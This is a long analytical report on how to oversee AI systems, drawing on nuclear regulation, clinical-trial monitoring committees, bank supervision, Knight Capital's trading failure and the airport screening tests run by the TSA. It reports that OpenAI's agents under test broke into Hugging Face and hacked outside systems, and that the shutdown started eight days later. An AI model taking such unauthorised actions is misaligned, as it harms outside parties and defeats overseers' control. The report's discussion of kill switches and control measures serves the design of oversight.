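| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first | None; Anthropic made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit |

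OpenAI's September pause had a definite cause, so it looks more like the result of a threshold than Anthropic's delay does. But unless a company has written down beforehand that such an event will stop training, and what must happen before training resumes, its managers decide both under pressure. Anthropic set its higher standard and the delay at about the same time. These pauses show that companies will sometimes give something up for safety, but they are weak evidence of what the same companies would do if a rule required a longer stop.

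Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay on the group's behalf but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Both judgements can be right, because a delay can set one company back a good deal while its competitors carry on. The forecast also measures only time gained, so it would not count other benefits, such as Anthropic using the six weeks to make its model harder to steal.

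### Making a threshold harder to ignore

Publishing a record of every exception would be a fairly easy improvement. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that it had extended the interval to six months. The company said the extra days had produced better tests, which may well be true. Because it disclosed this, outsiders could see that it had responded to a small breach by doubling the time allowed.

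Anthropic's current policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, generally in risk reports published every three to six months. An exception to a serious threshold should probably be recorded before it takes effect, with the evidence, reason, approver and end date. Had the NRC followed this practice in December 2001, it would have had to write that it was accepting a risk five times its usual limit.

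Early signals can also have binding consequences, provided the first response is not too disruptive. In GAO's 2011 survey, 23 of 29 experts and other stakeholders wanted to modify prompt corrective action. One of the three options they favoured most was an additional trigger, such as loan quality, though GAO cautioned that this might be difficult to implement. Early signals cause more false alarms, so they are better suited to forcing an inspection than a shutdown. For example, the NRC could have required plants to examine the whole vessel lid at the next refuelling whenever unidentified leakage stayed at twice its past level for a month. At Davis-Besse, this rule would have required an examination in spring 2000, nearly two years before workers found the hole.

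A threshold also needs a default for when nobody can tell whether a system has crossed it. A rule could require the operator to show by a fixed date that the system is below the threshold, or else apply the safeguards. Anthropic's precautionary approach in 2025 worked roughly this way. The NRC had set a date for Davis-Besse but did not specify what FirstEnergy had to prove.

Outside enforcement is the most direct answer to the argument about competitors, because no company falls behind the others if a rule stops them all. Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. For now, the policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether the results were safe. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also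 been able to request an external review of a risk report.

However, the NRC and the Federal Reserve were outside regulators, and both hesitated when the evidence was incomplete. Outside regulators therefore need written defaults as much as companies do. For the most serious thresholds, it would also help if someone who had no part in the negotiations had to approve any exception. GAO and the NRC's inspector general had that independence, but they examined the Davis-Besse decision only after the hole had been found.

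## What should an oversight committee's charter say, and who can stop a running system?

In 2001 the officials who decided how long Davis-Besse could keep running were also negotiating with its owner, and nobody outside those talks had to agree. An oversight committee can provide a second opinion, but only if it already has the necessary information and authority when the dispute begins. A charter defines what the committee oversees, who sits on it, and what it may see and do. Clinical trials have the most developed charters.

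### What a trial's monitoring committee can see

In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the results at intervals while the trial is running. It usually consists of a few doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, none of whom works for the sponsor, the company or public body responsible for the trial. Most such trials are blinded, so patients, their doctors and the sponsor do not know who is getting the drug, but the committee does. A separate statistician prepares a confidential report that splits the results by treatment, and the members discuss it in a closed session without the sponsor.

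Suppose 1,000 patients have joined a trial, half of them on the drug, and 30 have died. The sponsor sees only the total, which may be about what it expected. The committee sees that 22 died in the drug group and eight in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. A sponsor that knew these figures might be tempted to change the trial's goals, and doctors who heard rumours of them might stop enrolling patients.

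Most of these committees can only recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, often using the stopping boundaries described earlier, and the sponsor decides. In 2004, the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative was divided over whether to stop the part of the trial that tested oestrogen alone. The sponsor, the US National Institutes of Health, ended it after finding a higher risk of stroke.

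A committee without formal power can still have a good deal of influence if it also communicates with someone other than the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen newer data, wrote to the company and the US agencies supporting the trial, warning that the figure might rest on outdated information. One of those agencies made the concern public within a day, and later that week AstraZeneca reported an efficacy of 76%.

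An AI committee needs information that the product team has not selected, but rarely needs secrecy about which customers got which treatment. METR's investigators at OpenAI lacked such independently selected information at first.

### A charter, clause by clause

The table adapts a trial committee's charter to the bank in the earlier examples. The middle column describes common practice, and individual charters differ.

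| Clause | Trial committee | The bank's AI committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One trial, or several related ones | Every high-risk system in the register, including pilots and internal tools |
| Members | At least three, including a statistician | Seven: one each from model risk, security, law, finance and customer complaints, plus two outsiders |
| Conflicts of interest | No job with the sponsor and no significant financial stake in the result | Nobody votes on a system that affects their own bonus |
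| Information | Results split by treatment, from a separate statistician | Random samples and full logs, directly from the monitoring staff; notice of serious alarms the same day |
| Quorum | Often a majority, including the statistician | Four members, or two for an emergency stop |
| Powers | Recommend | Restrict or stop any system; approve restarts |
| Deadlines | Meetings at planned points, plus extra ones if needed | A decision within five working days; without one, restrictions stay in place |
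| Dissent | The committee seeks consensus and reports a split | Any member may send a written dissent to the bank's board |
| Minutes | A closed version stays confidential until the trial ends | Evidence, reasons and votes, within two days |
| Overruling | The sponsor can reject the advice | Only the chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board before the system restarts |

A charter's scope can easily be too narrow. A charter that covered only released products would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

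Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI than in medicine. A drug company can usually find a cardiologist with no stake in its product, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for an AI company or own shares in one. The bank can let these people attend meetings and answer questions but not vote. It should also pay outside members a fixed fee, so that their income does not depend on what they decide. Without such rules, the committee is unlikely to provide the effective challenge that bank supervisors look for.

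The quorum determines whether the committee can act in an emergency. If each of the seven members has a 60% chance of answering the phone within an hour on a Saturday night, at least four will answer only about 71% of the time, and at least two about 98% of the time. A quorum of two is reasonable for stopping a system until Monday, though it would be too small for approving a new one.

The deadline clause needs a default because committees often postpone hard decisions. If restrictions lapse when members fail to agree, anyone who wants the system back only has to delay. Keeping the restrictions in place gives the system's owner a reason to supply the missing evidence quickly.

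It is less clear whether a committee should give orders or only recommendations. Managers know more about how a shutdown would affect customers, and they remain responsible for the result. Advisers may also speak more freely if their advice does not automatically stop a product. Advisory committees work fairly well in medicine, where a sponsor that ignores a safety warning may later have to explain why to a regulator with access to the committee's minutes. A company's AI committee often has no such regulator, so it needs either binding power to stop a system or a guaranteed way to take its concerns to somebody outside management.

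### How AI oversight bodies compare

Governments and AI companies have set up bodies with some of these features. OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-21 requires large federal agencies to have an AI governance board of senior officials, chaired by the agency's deputy head or an equivalent. OpenAI set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose some of the company's directors. In September 2026 six companies promised in the White House Accord to have a board committee oversee safety controls.

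| Clause | Federal agency board | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Committee under the Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The agency's use of AI | Safety and security of OpenAI's models | Mainly the choice of directors | Controls and audits of frontier models |
| Members | Agency officials | Directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation; the chair is not a director of the company | Trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic | Independent directors of the company |
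| Information | From the agency's own staff | Safety evaluations of major models | Notice of some major company decisions; may request an outside review of a risk report | Reports from control teams and auditors |
| Power to stop a system | Through the agency's ordinary authority | Can require safeguards and halt a release | None directly; can elect a majority of the board | Must ensure that the company fixes problems; no stated power to halt |
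| Who can overrule it | Head of the agency | Probably the foundation's board | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms | Not stated |

Under M-25-21, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum safeguards unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must explain in writing why the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB, which is outside the agency. But the officer also has the job of promoting AI in the agency, which a trial committee would consider a conflict of interest.

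OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to block a system, but its agreements spell out that power for releases, and the agents did their damage in July before any release. A committee also needs to hear about problems in time. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A charter can reduce the risk that such warnings reach the committee late or not at all by letting any employee write to it without going through a manager.

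Anthropic's trust comes closest to a trial committee in how it handles conflicts of interest. But its main power is slow, because trustees who disagree with a decision have to work through the directors they elect. That may be adequate for a year-long dispute about strategy, but it is too slow to stop an agent the same day.

None of the four apparently has a public deadline for deciding what to do about a system that is already running.

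### What the White House Accord commits companies to

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The document carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and it asks each company for four layers of control:

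- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

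This structure is sensible and close to what banks have used for years. The document's wording is looser than some coverage suggests. Webindia123 writes that it "mandates" the layers, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies "should" establish them. The signatories do say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

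The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides what it intends, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticizes the Accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The reported text also contains no threshold for stopping a model, no time limit for repairs and no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

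Nobody outside the companies can enforce the Accord itself. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In practice, enforcement falls to the board committee, whose members get their seats from the company they oversee.

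Other laws might give the promises some force. If a company falsely told the public that it had complied, an attorney general could try to treat the statement as deceptive, much as California already accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The News International reports that Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Someone outside the company would then read the auditors' reports, as was the case with AstraZeneca's monitoring board.

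The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force:

| Date | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

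The deadlines fall in an awkward order. The auditor is due a month before the standards it could use to judge the controls, and the board committee may hold its review on the day those standards are due. At its first meeting, the committee will probably be able to establish little more than whether the team, the auditor and the documents exist. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The softer verb for the board meeting comes from the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

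Still, a public date makes a missed commitment visible. The signatories have also acknowledged that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Anthropic's Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes how the US administration used its export authority as a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It objects that this authority is opaque and lets officials issue arbitrary enforcement letters. Export control can therefore stop a model, but it lacks most of what a charter should contain, such as stated grounds, a record of the reasons, and conditions for a restart.

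### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Even a committee with full authority may be far too slow to stop a running system. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US shares, began using new software to send customers' orders to the market. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later issued an order against Knight that describes what went wrong.

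A technician had copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders repeatedly because it no longer registered that they had already gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

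From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Of the parts of a complete escalation threshold, Knight had a signal but no owner, deadline or required action. Somebody who understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to take one server offline.

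After the market opened, staff had to diagnose the fault while the firm was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. That activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, partly for lacking adequate controls of this kind.

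The staff on duty at Knight needed a switch that stopped all orders at once and an instruction to use it without waiting to understand the cause, and giving a committee more authority would not have saved the firm.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops since the crash of 1987. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, though neither stop applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. The 7% stop halted the market four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide whether a fall is justified before trading stops, and the pause gives people time to find out.

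A badly placed circuit breaker can cause some of the panic it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and stopped it for the day at 7%. The regulator suspended it after four trading days, two of which had ended early. The two limits were so close that, once trading resumed after the pause, investors had a reason to sell before the second limit was reached. The wider gap between the American limits makes a rush to sell less likely.

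Market-wide circuit breakers would not have stopped Knight, because the index hardly moved that day. The EU's rules for trading algorithms, in force since 2018, require controls at each firm. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping everything. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff, who do not share the traders' interest in continuing, must either have direct access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does.

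These rules go further than the EU AI Act, which will require high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The Act does not set a time limit in seconds for the halt. That seems reasonable for an AI system that ranks job applicants, but less so for an agent that moves money, which is much more like a trading algorithm.

OpenAI now has something close to a kill function for its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If Knight had stopped its losses after 35 seconds, it would have lost about $6 million at its average rate, instead of $460 million.

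However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In July, OpenAI did not begin to shut its test down until eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face started, so carrying out the order faster would have made little difference. Halting a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done, such as copying a password or starting an ordinary program that keeps running without it.

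### Which decisions can wait for a meeting?

A committee can make a decision itself if the harm that accumulates in the meantime is acceptable. As a rough guide:

time available = acceptable loss / loss per unit of time

That time has to cover noticing the fault, deciding what to do and carrying it out. The table applies the formula to a failure like Knight's and to the bank's refund agent, which handles 20,000 refunds a month and costs the bank $125 for each wrong one. The acceptable losses are assumptions.

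| Fault | Rate of loss | Acceptable loss | Time available | Who can stop it in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refund agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2% | $25,000 a month | $50,000 | Two months | The committee, at an ordinary meeting |
| The agent gets every refund wrong | About $3,400 an hour | $50,000 | About 15 hours | A duty manager, or two committee members by phone |
| Trading software fails as Knight's did | $10 million a minute | $1 million | Six seconds | Only software |

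The same agent appears in two rows, so the bank should delegate by type of fault rather than by system. In the last row, an alert that took the full five seconds allowed under the EU rules would leave one second for everything else. Software has to block some harms in advance, such as a payment to someone on a sanctions list, because there is no time to respond.

The formula works badly when nobody can put a price on the harm, as with a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, or when the damage is hard to see as it happens. OpenAI had no running total of losses in July. The trigger then has to be an event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, and the safer default is to stop and investigate.

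The charter should set different rules for stopping and restarting a system. Stopping the refund agent by mistake delays some customers' money by a few hours, while mistakenly letting it run can do far more harm, so one person or a program should be able to stop it alone. A restart is rarely as urgent and benefits from several opinions, so it can wait for the committee. The charter should also protect a duty manager who mistakenly stops a system in good faith. Otherwise, the next manager will wait to be certain before stopping one.

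This asymmetry has limits. If a hospital's sepsis model or a bank's fraud detector is switched off by mistake, patients or customers immediately lose protection. For these systems, the automatic response might be to switch to an older version or add human checks, and only a person on duty could stop the system completely.

Even when others can stop the system, the committee sets the limits in advance, decides who may act alone, reviews every stop soon afterwards and adjusts limits that have caused too many false alarms. It also keeps the decisions that depend more on values than on speed, such as how many wrongly refused refunds the bank should tolerate to catch one more fraud.

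### What has to happen once a system is off

Switching a system off does not reverse what it has already done. A kill function that cancels open orders leaves completed trades in place. When Knight stopped trading, it still had billions of dollars' worth of unintended positions, in shares it had bought or had sold without owning, and it had to close them at a loss.

For an AI agent, "off" needs a precise definition. The bank has to stop the model, cancel queued tasks, withdraw the agent's login, stop any helper agents it has started and preserve the logs. Someone must then review the unfinished cases, because the agent may have told a customer that a refund was coming without sending it. The agent must have no access to these controls, so that the bank can stop it whether or not it follows instructions.

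The bank also needs another way to do the work. There are several fallbacks, and each has a cost:

- Staff take over. At six minutes each, 20,000 refunds need 2,000 hours a month, or about 12 full-time employees. A bank that dismissed its refund team after buying the agent no longer has this option.
- An earlier version of the agent takes over. This is quick if the fault came with an update, but the supplier may have withdrawn the old version, and Knight's experience shows that going back can make things worse if nobody understands the fault.
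- A simple rule handles the easy cases. The bank could automatically refund purchases under $20 that a shop has confirmed as returned, and leave the rest for staff.
- The service waits. Customers can usually wait two days for a refund, but the tenants who rely on the city office for rent support may not be able to wait two weeks.

A weak fallback also makes the committee less likely to use its power. If stopping the rent assistant means that nobody processes applications, members will find reasons to keep it running even when it is faulty. The charter should therefore require a workable fallback before a system goes live, with named staff who know how to do the job without it. The committee should check the fallback again whenever the organisation cuts those staff, because the cuts can leave it unable to stop the system in practice, even though the charter still gives it that power.

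## How can the oversight process itself be tested?

The bank could test whether it can manage without its refund agent by switching the agent off on a quiet day and checking whether refunds still go out, which it could not learn from reading the charter. Oversight tests vary a lot in what they can prove, because people may not follow a procedure that exists on paper, or may follow it carefully and still catch nothing.

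| Question | How the bank could check | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the procedure exist? | Read the charter and the escalation table | Nobody follows them |
| Do people follow it? | Confirm that staff rechecked 250 refunds each month and answered alarms on time | Staff look at the refunds but miss the errors |
| Would it catch a real problem? | Slip wrong refunds into the sample and see who notices and what they do | The next real problem is of a kind that nobody thought to plant |

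Knight Capital's system sent staff 97 emails about its fault before the market opened, so an auditor who checked only whether messages were sent would have found nothing wrong. Audits still often stop at the first two questions because records are easy to check, while a realistic test takes planning and can disrupt work.

### How the US nuclear regulator grades itself

The NRC grades its own oversight with colours, much as it grades reactors. Under NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Program* (2022), a green metric meets its target and a yellow one needs a closer look. If a metric is red, staff must plan improvements or justify why the result does not point to a problem. Each year headquarters also audits one regional office, using a yes-or-no checklist and a deeper study of one or two topics. After any significant change to the process, staff must review whether it worked and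 what side effects it had. If a plant falls into Column 4 of the action matrix, inspectors also examine whether the NRC noticed the decline.

*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024* (Aird, 2025) reports that 16 of the 17 metrics were green for 2024. The exception was staffing, because nine of the inspectors' offices at reactor sites had less than 90% of their staff. That year's audit concluded that one region was carrying out the oversight process effectively, and made 12 recommendations, eight of them for headquarters.

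The next year was worse, with 12 green metrics, two yellow and three red (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). The red metrics covered completing required inspections, issuing inspection reports, and giving resident inspectors varied experience to keep them objective. Aird attributes all three red ratings to the government shutdown that autumn and expects the metrics to recover in 2026.

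These metrics mostly show whether inspectors did their planned work. A region could be green on all of them even if its inspectors saw rust in a filter and did not know what it meant, as happened at Davis-Besse. Self-assessment is also easy to postpone. In *Proposed Suspension of Some Staff Self-Assessment Activities*, Gavrilas (2025) asked the commissioners in January 2025 to suspend parts of it for 2024 and 2025 because a new law already required similar work. They agreed, and Aird's summary for 2025 lists no regional audit.

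### The 38% cut in inspections

The work that the new law required led to the biggest change in the oversight process since it began. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to cut baseline inspections, the routine ones that every plant receives, by 38%. King gives the annual hours for a typical site with two reactors:

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
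| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The main reason was that plant safety had improved faster than inspection hours had fallen. Over 25 years, the yearly number of possible precursors to a serious accident fell by about 60%. Inspectors have made about 70% fewer findings worse than Green per year since 2015 than before. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7%. The 2024 law and a 2025 executive order also directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, approved most of the plan but called the comparison of hours misleading, because hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and had already fallen since then.

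Better performance is a fair reason to inspect less, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement the inspections caused. King concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours are enough. The drawbacks he lists of inspecting less include missing design faults and finding the early signs that a plant is getting worse later.

The commissioners cut engineering inspections, which look for such design faults, more deeply than King had proposed. The inspections took an average of 280 hours a year, and King wanted to reduce that to 175 hours a year. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* reports that the commission, at its chairman's request, instead approved 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. Crowell had wanted a thorough review of the new inspections before any such cut. The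 old inspections dated only from 2023, and the commission also dropped its planned review of them. It plans instead to review the new inspections two years after they begin.

King also wanted to abolish a team inspection of each operator's own system for finding and fixing problems, because the team had found nothing worse than Green in ten years. Crowell replied that this misses the team's purpose, which is to check whether the operator's system works. He seems right, because the inspection is itself a test of oversight, and the team should find little if the operator's system is sound. The commissioners kept the inspection but made the team smaller and sent it every three years instead of every two.

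NRC staff aim to finish assessing the changes by December 2028. The assessment will be difficult because the commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a finding. A fault now generally needs to have had an actual effect, such as disabling safety equipment, to count as a finding, so the number of findings will probably fall even if plants get no safer.

Crowell asked staff to name, by the end of 2026, the indicators they would use and the results that would count as a bad sign. The commission's written decision omits that request but orders a further assessment of the combined effect of this and other rule changes. One useful indicator would be the number of faults discovered because they disrupted a plant, since it depends less on what inspectors choose to write down. In King's data, such findings fell by roughly 25% to 50% over 20 years, while the number found by inspectors varied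 much more.

### Aviation's audits of national regulators

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited whether countries can oversee their own airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors work through several hundred questions, and a country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The world average in recent years has been close to 70%. India's score rose from about 70% to about 86% after an audit in November 2022.

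Five of the audit's eight elements concern what a country has set up: laws, regulations, an authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern what it does, namely licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. Countries tend to score better on having laws than on surveillance or resolving problems, so many have procedures that they do not fully carry out.

Because every question has the same weight, a missing manual can lower a country's score as much as a lack of inspections. ICAO therefore publishes a separate warning when it finds an urgent danger. It issued one for Thailand in 2015 over how the country certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, after Thailand had recertified its airlines. The NRC's yellow and red metrics have no such consequences.

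### Planting known cases

Neither ICAO's questions nor the NRC's metrics show whether a particular inspector would notice a particular fault. The most direct way to find out is to plant one. Airports do this with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the machine displays a message that the threat was fictional and records a hit. This gives supervisors each screener's detection rate at little cost, but only for the X-ray stage. Covert tests, in which a tester carries a dummy weapon through the checkpoint, also cover the scanners and searches.

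Screeners at US airports have often done poorly in covert tests. They missed 13% of the test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. In 2015, according to leaked results, they failed 67 of 70 tests by the homeland security department's inspector general. These figures do not form a trend, because the testers, the objects and the difficulty all changed. Results also depend on who runs the test. GAO reported in 2016 that screeners did worse when a contractor ran a set of covert tests than when Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff ran them.

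A test helps only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds. GAO reported in 2019 that, as of September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses its covert testers had submitted to a new repair process since 2015.

The bank could use the same method by hiding five wrong refunds each month among those that staff recheck. Someone outside the team would keep a sealed list of the planted refunds, so that the bank never pays them or counts them as the agent's errors. Suppose staff catch all 60 in a year. Staff who miss 5% of errors would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of doing that, so the bank can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 5%.

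| Planted cases, all caught | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Missed errors also weaken the bank's thresholds. If the agent's error rate doubles to 2% but staff catch only 70% of the errors, the bank sees a rate of 1.4%. If the alarm is set at eight errors in 250, the average wait for it rises from 7.6 months to more than three years.

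Planted cases can make people more alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A later study found the same pattern among radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had planted in their normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the images showed cancer. A bank that planted 50 wrong refunds a month would probably overestimate how many errors its staff normally catch. It should plant few enough that errors stay about as rare as usual, even though collecting enough cases will then take longer.

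### Do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Many organisations rely on a person to review an AI system's decisions, and researchers have tested such reviewers by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

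| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Long | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. In normal use, a good system would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so its reviewers might be even less alert. But radiologists may take more care with real patients than in an experiment.

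Reviewers seem to do better when they have information that the system lacks. In a US county, a tool that scores reports of child neglect showed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. These workers had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion. An organisation that relies on human review should test its own reviewers on its own cases, since it can't infer much from either result about how they would do.

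### Drills, and who should run them

Planted cases test whether somebody notices a problem, and drills test what the whole organisation does next. Few drills are as demanding as the mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, that the law requires at US nuclear plants at least every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how they worked in 2025. Inspectors studied the site and, with advice from active-duty special forces, wrote scenarios aimed at its possible weaknesses. A mock attacking force then tried to reach enough safety equipment to cause a simulated release of radiation. A second security force defended against the mock attack while the normal one kept guarding the plant.

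By 1998 the NRC had run security drills at 57 plants, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). In 2025 the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, with never more than two in a year.

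In April 2026 the commissioners decided to hand the exercises over to the plants' operators. Safford sets out the steps:

- Until 2028 the NRC still runs one exercise per inspection, but operators may help to write the scenario, and the result is no longer a matter of passing or failing.
- After that, the NRC will observe a single exercise run by the operator.
- Staff must present a plan for the transition by June 2028.

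The NRC's own staff had recommended a different approach. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed two NRC exercises in one visit and no observation of operators' exercises. He argued that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. But he supported dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which had led to a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios.

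The NRC's Jeremy Groom defended the decision in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said operators know their plants better than the NRC does, which will make the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC will still choose the target. He argued that both sides can concentrate on learning when there is no verdict at the end. Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that the agency also said the change reflects the strong security plants already have.

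Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks operators will have too many chances to bias the exercise in their own favour. In the organisation's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and says the conflict of interest violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. The law requires the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results but lets the agency decide what is necessary, so Lyman's legal argument is less certain than his practical one.

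Groom makes a reasonable case for learning, and an operator's knowledge could improve a scenario. But the NRC could have had both benefits while still using its own attackers and recording its own verdict, even if only confidentially. TSA's experience suggests that the choice of tester can change the result. Dropping the verdicts also ends the only public series of results that could show whether the new exercises work as well as the old ones.

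The bank could run a much simpler drill. Somebody from outside the refund team tells the duty manager that the agent has just tried to pay an account on a sanctions list. An observer records how long it takes to cancel the agent's login, find the unfinished refunds and get staff processing them by hand. The duty manager should not know the date in advance, but somebody senior must, so the bank can call off the drill if a real emergency starts.

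### Estimating what every detector missed

Planted cases and drills test only for problems that somebody thought of. To estimate how many real incidents went unnoticed, an organisation can compare the results of two independent detection methods, using the same arithmetic as the earlier estimate of unregistered systems. Suppose staff who review random conversations find 40 incidents in a year, customer complaints reveal 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The reviewers found 20 of the 30 incidents in the complaints, or two thirds, so the estimated total is 40 / (2/3) = 60. The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so about ten went unnoticed.

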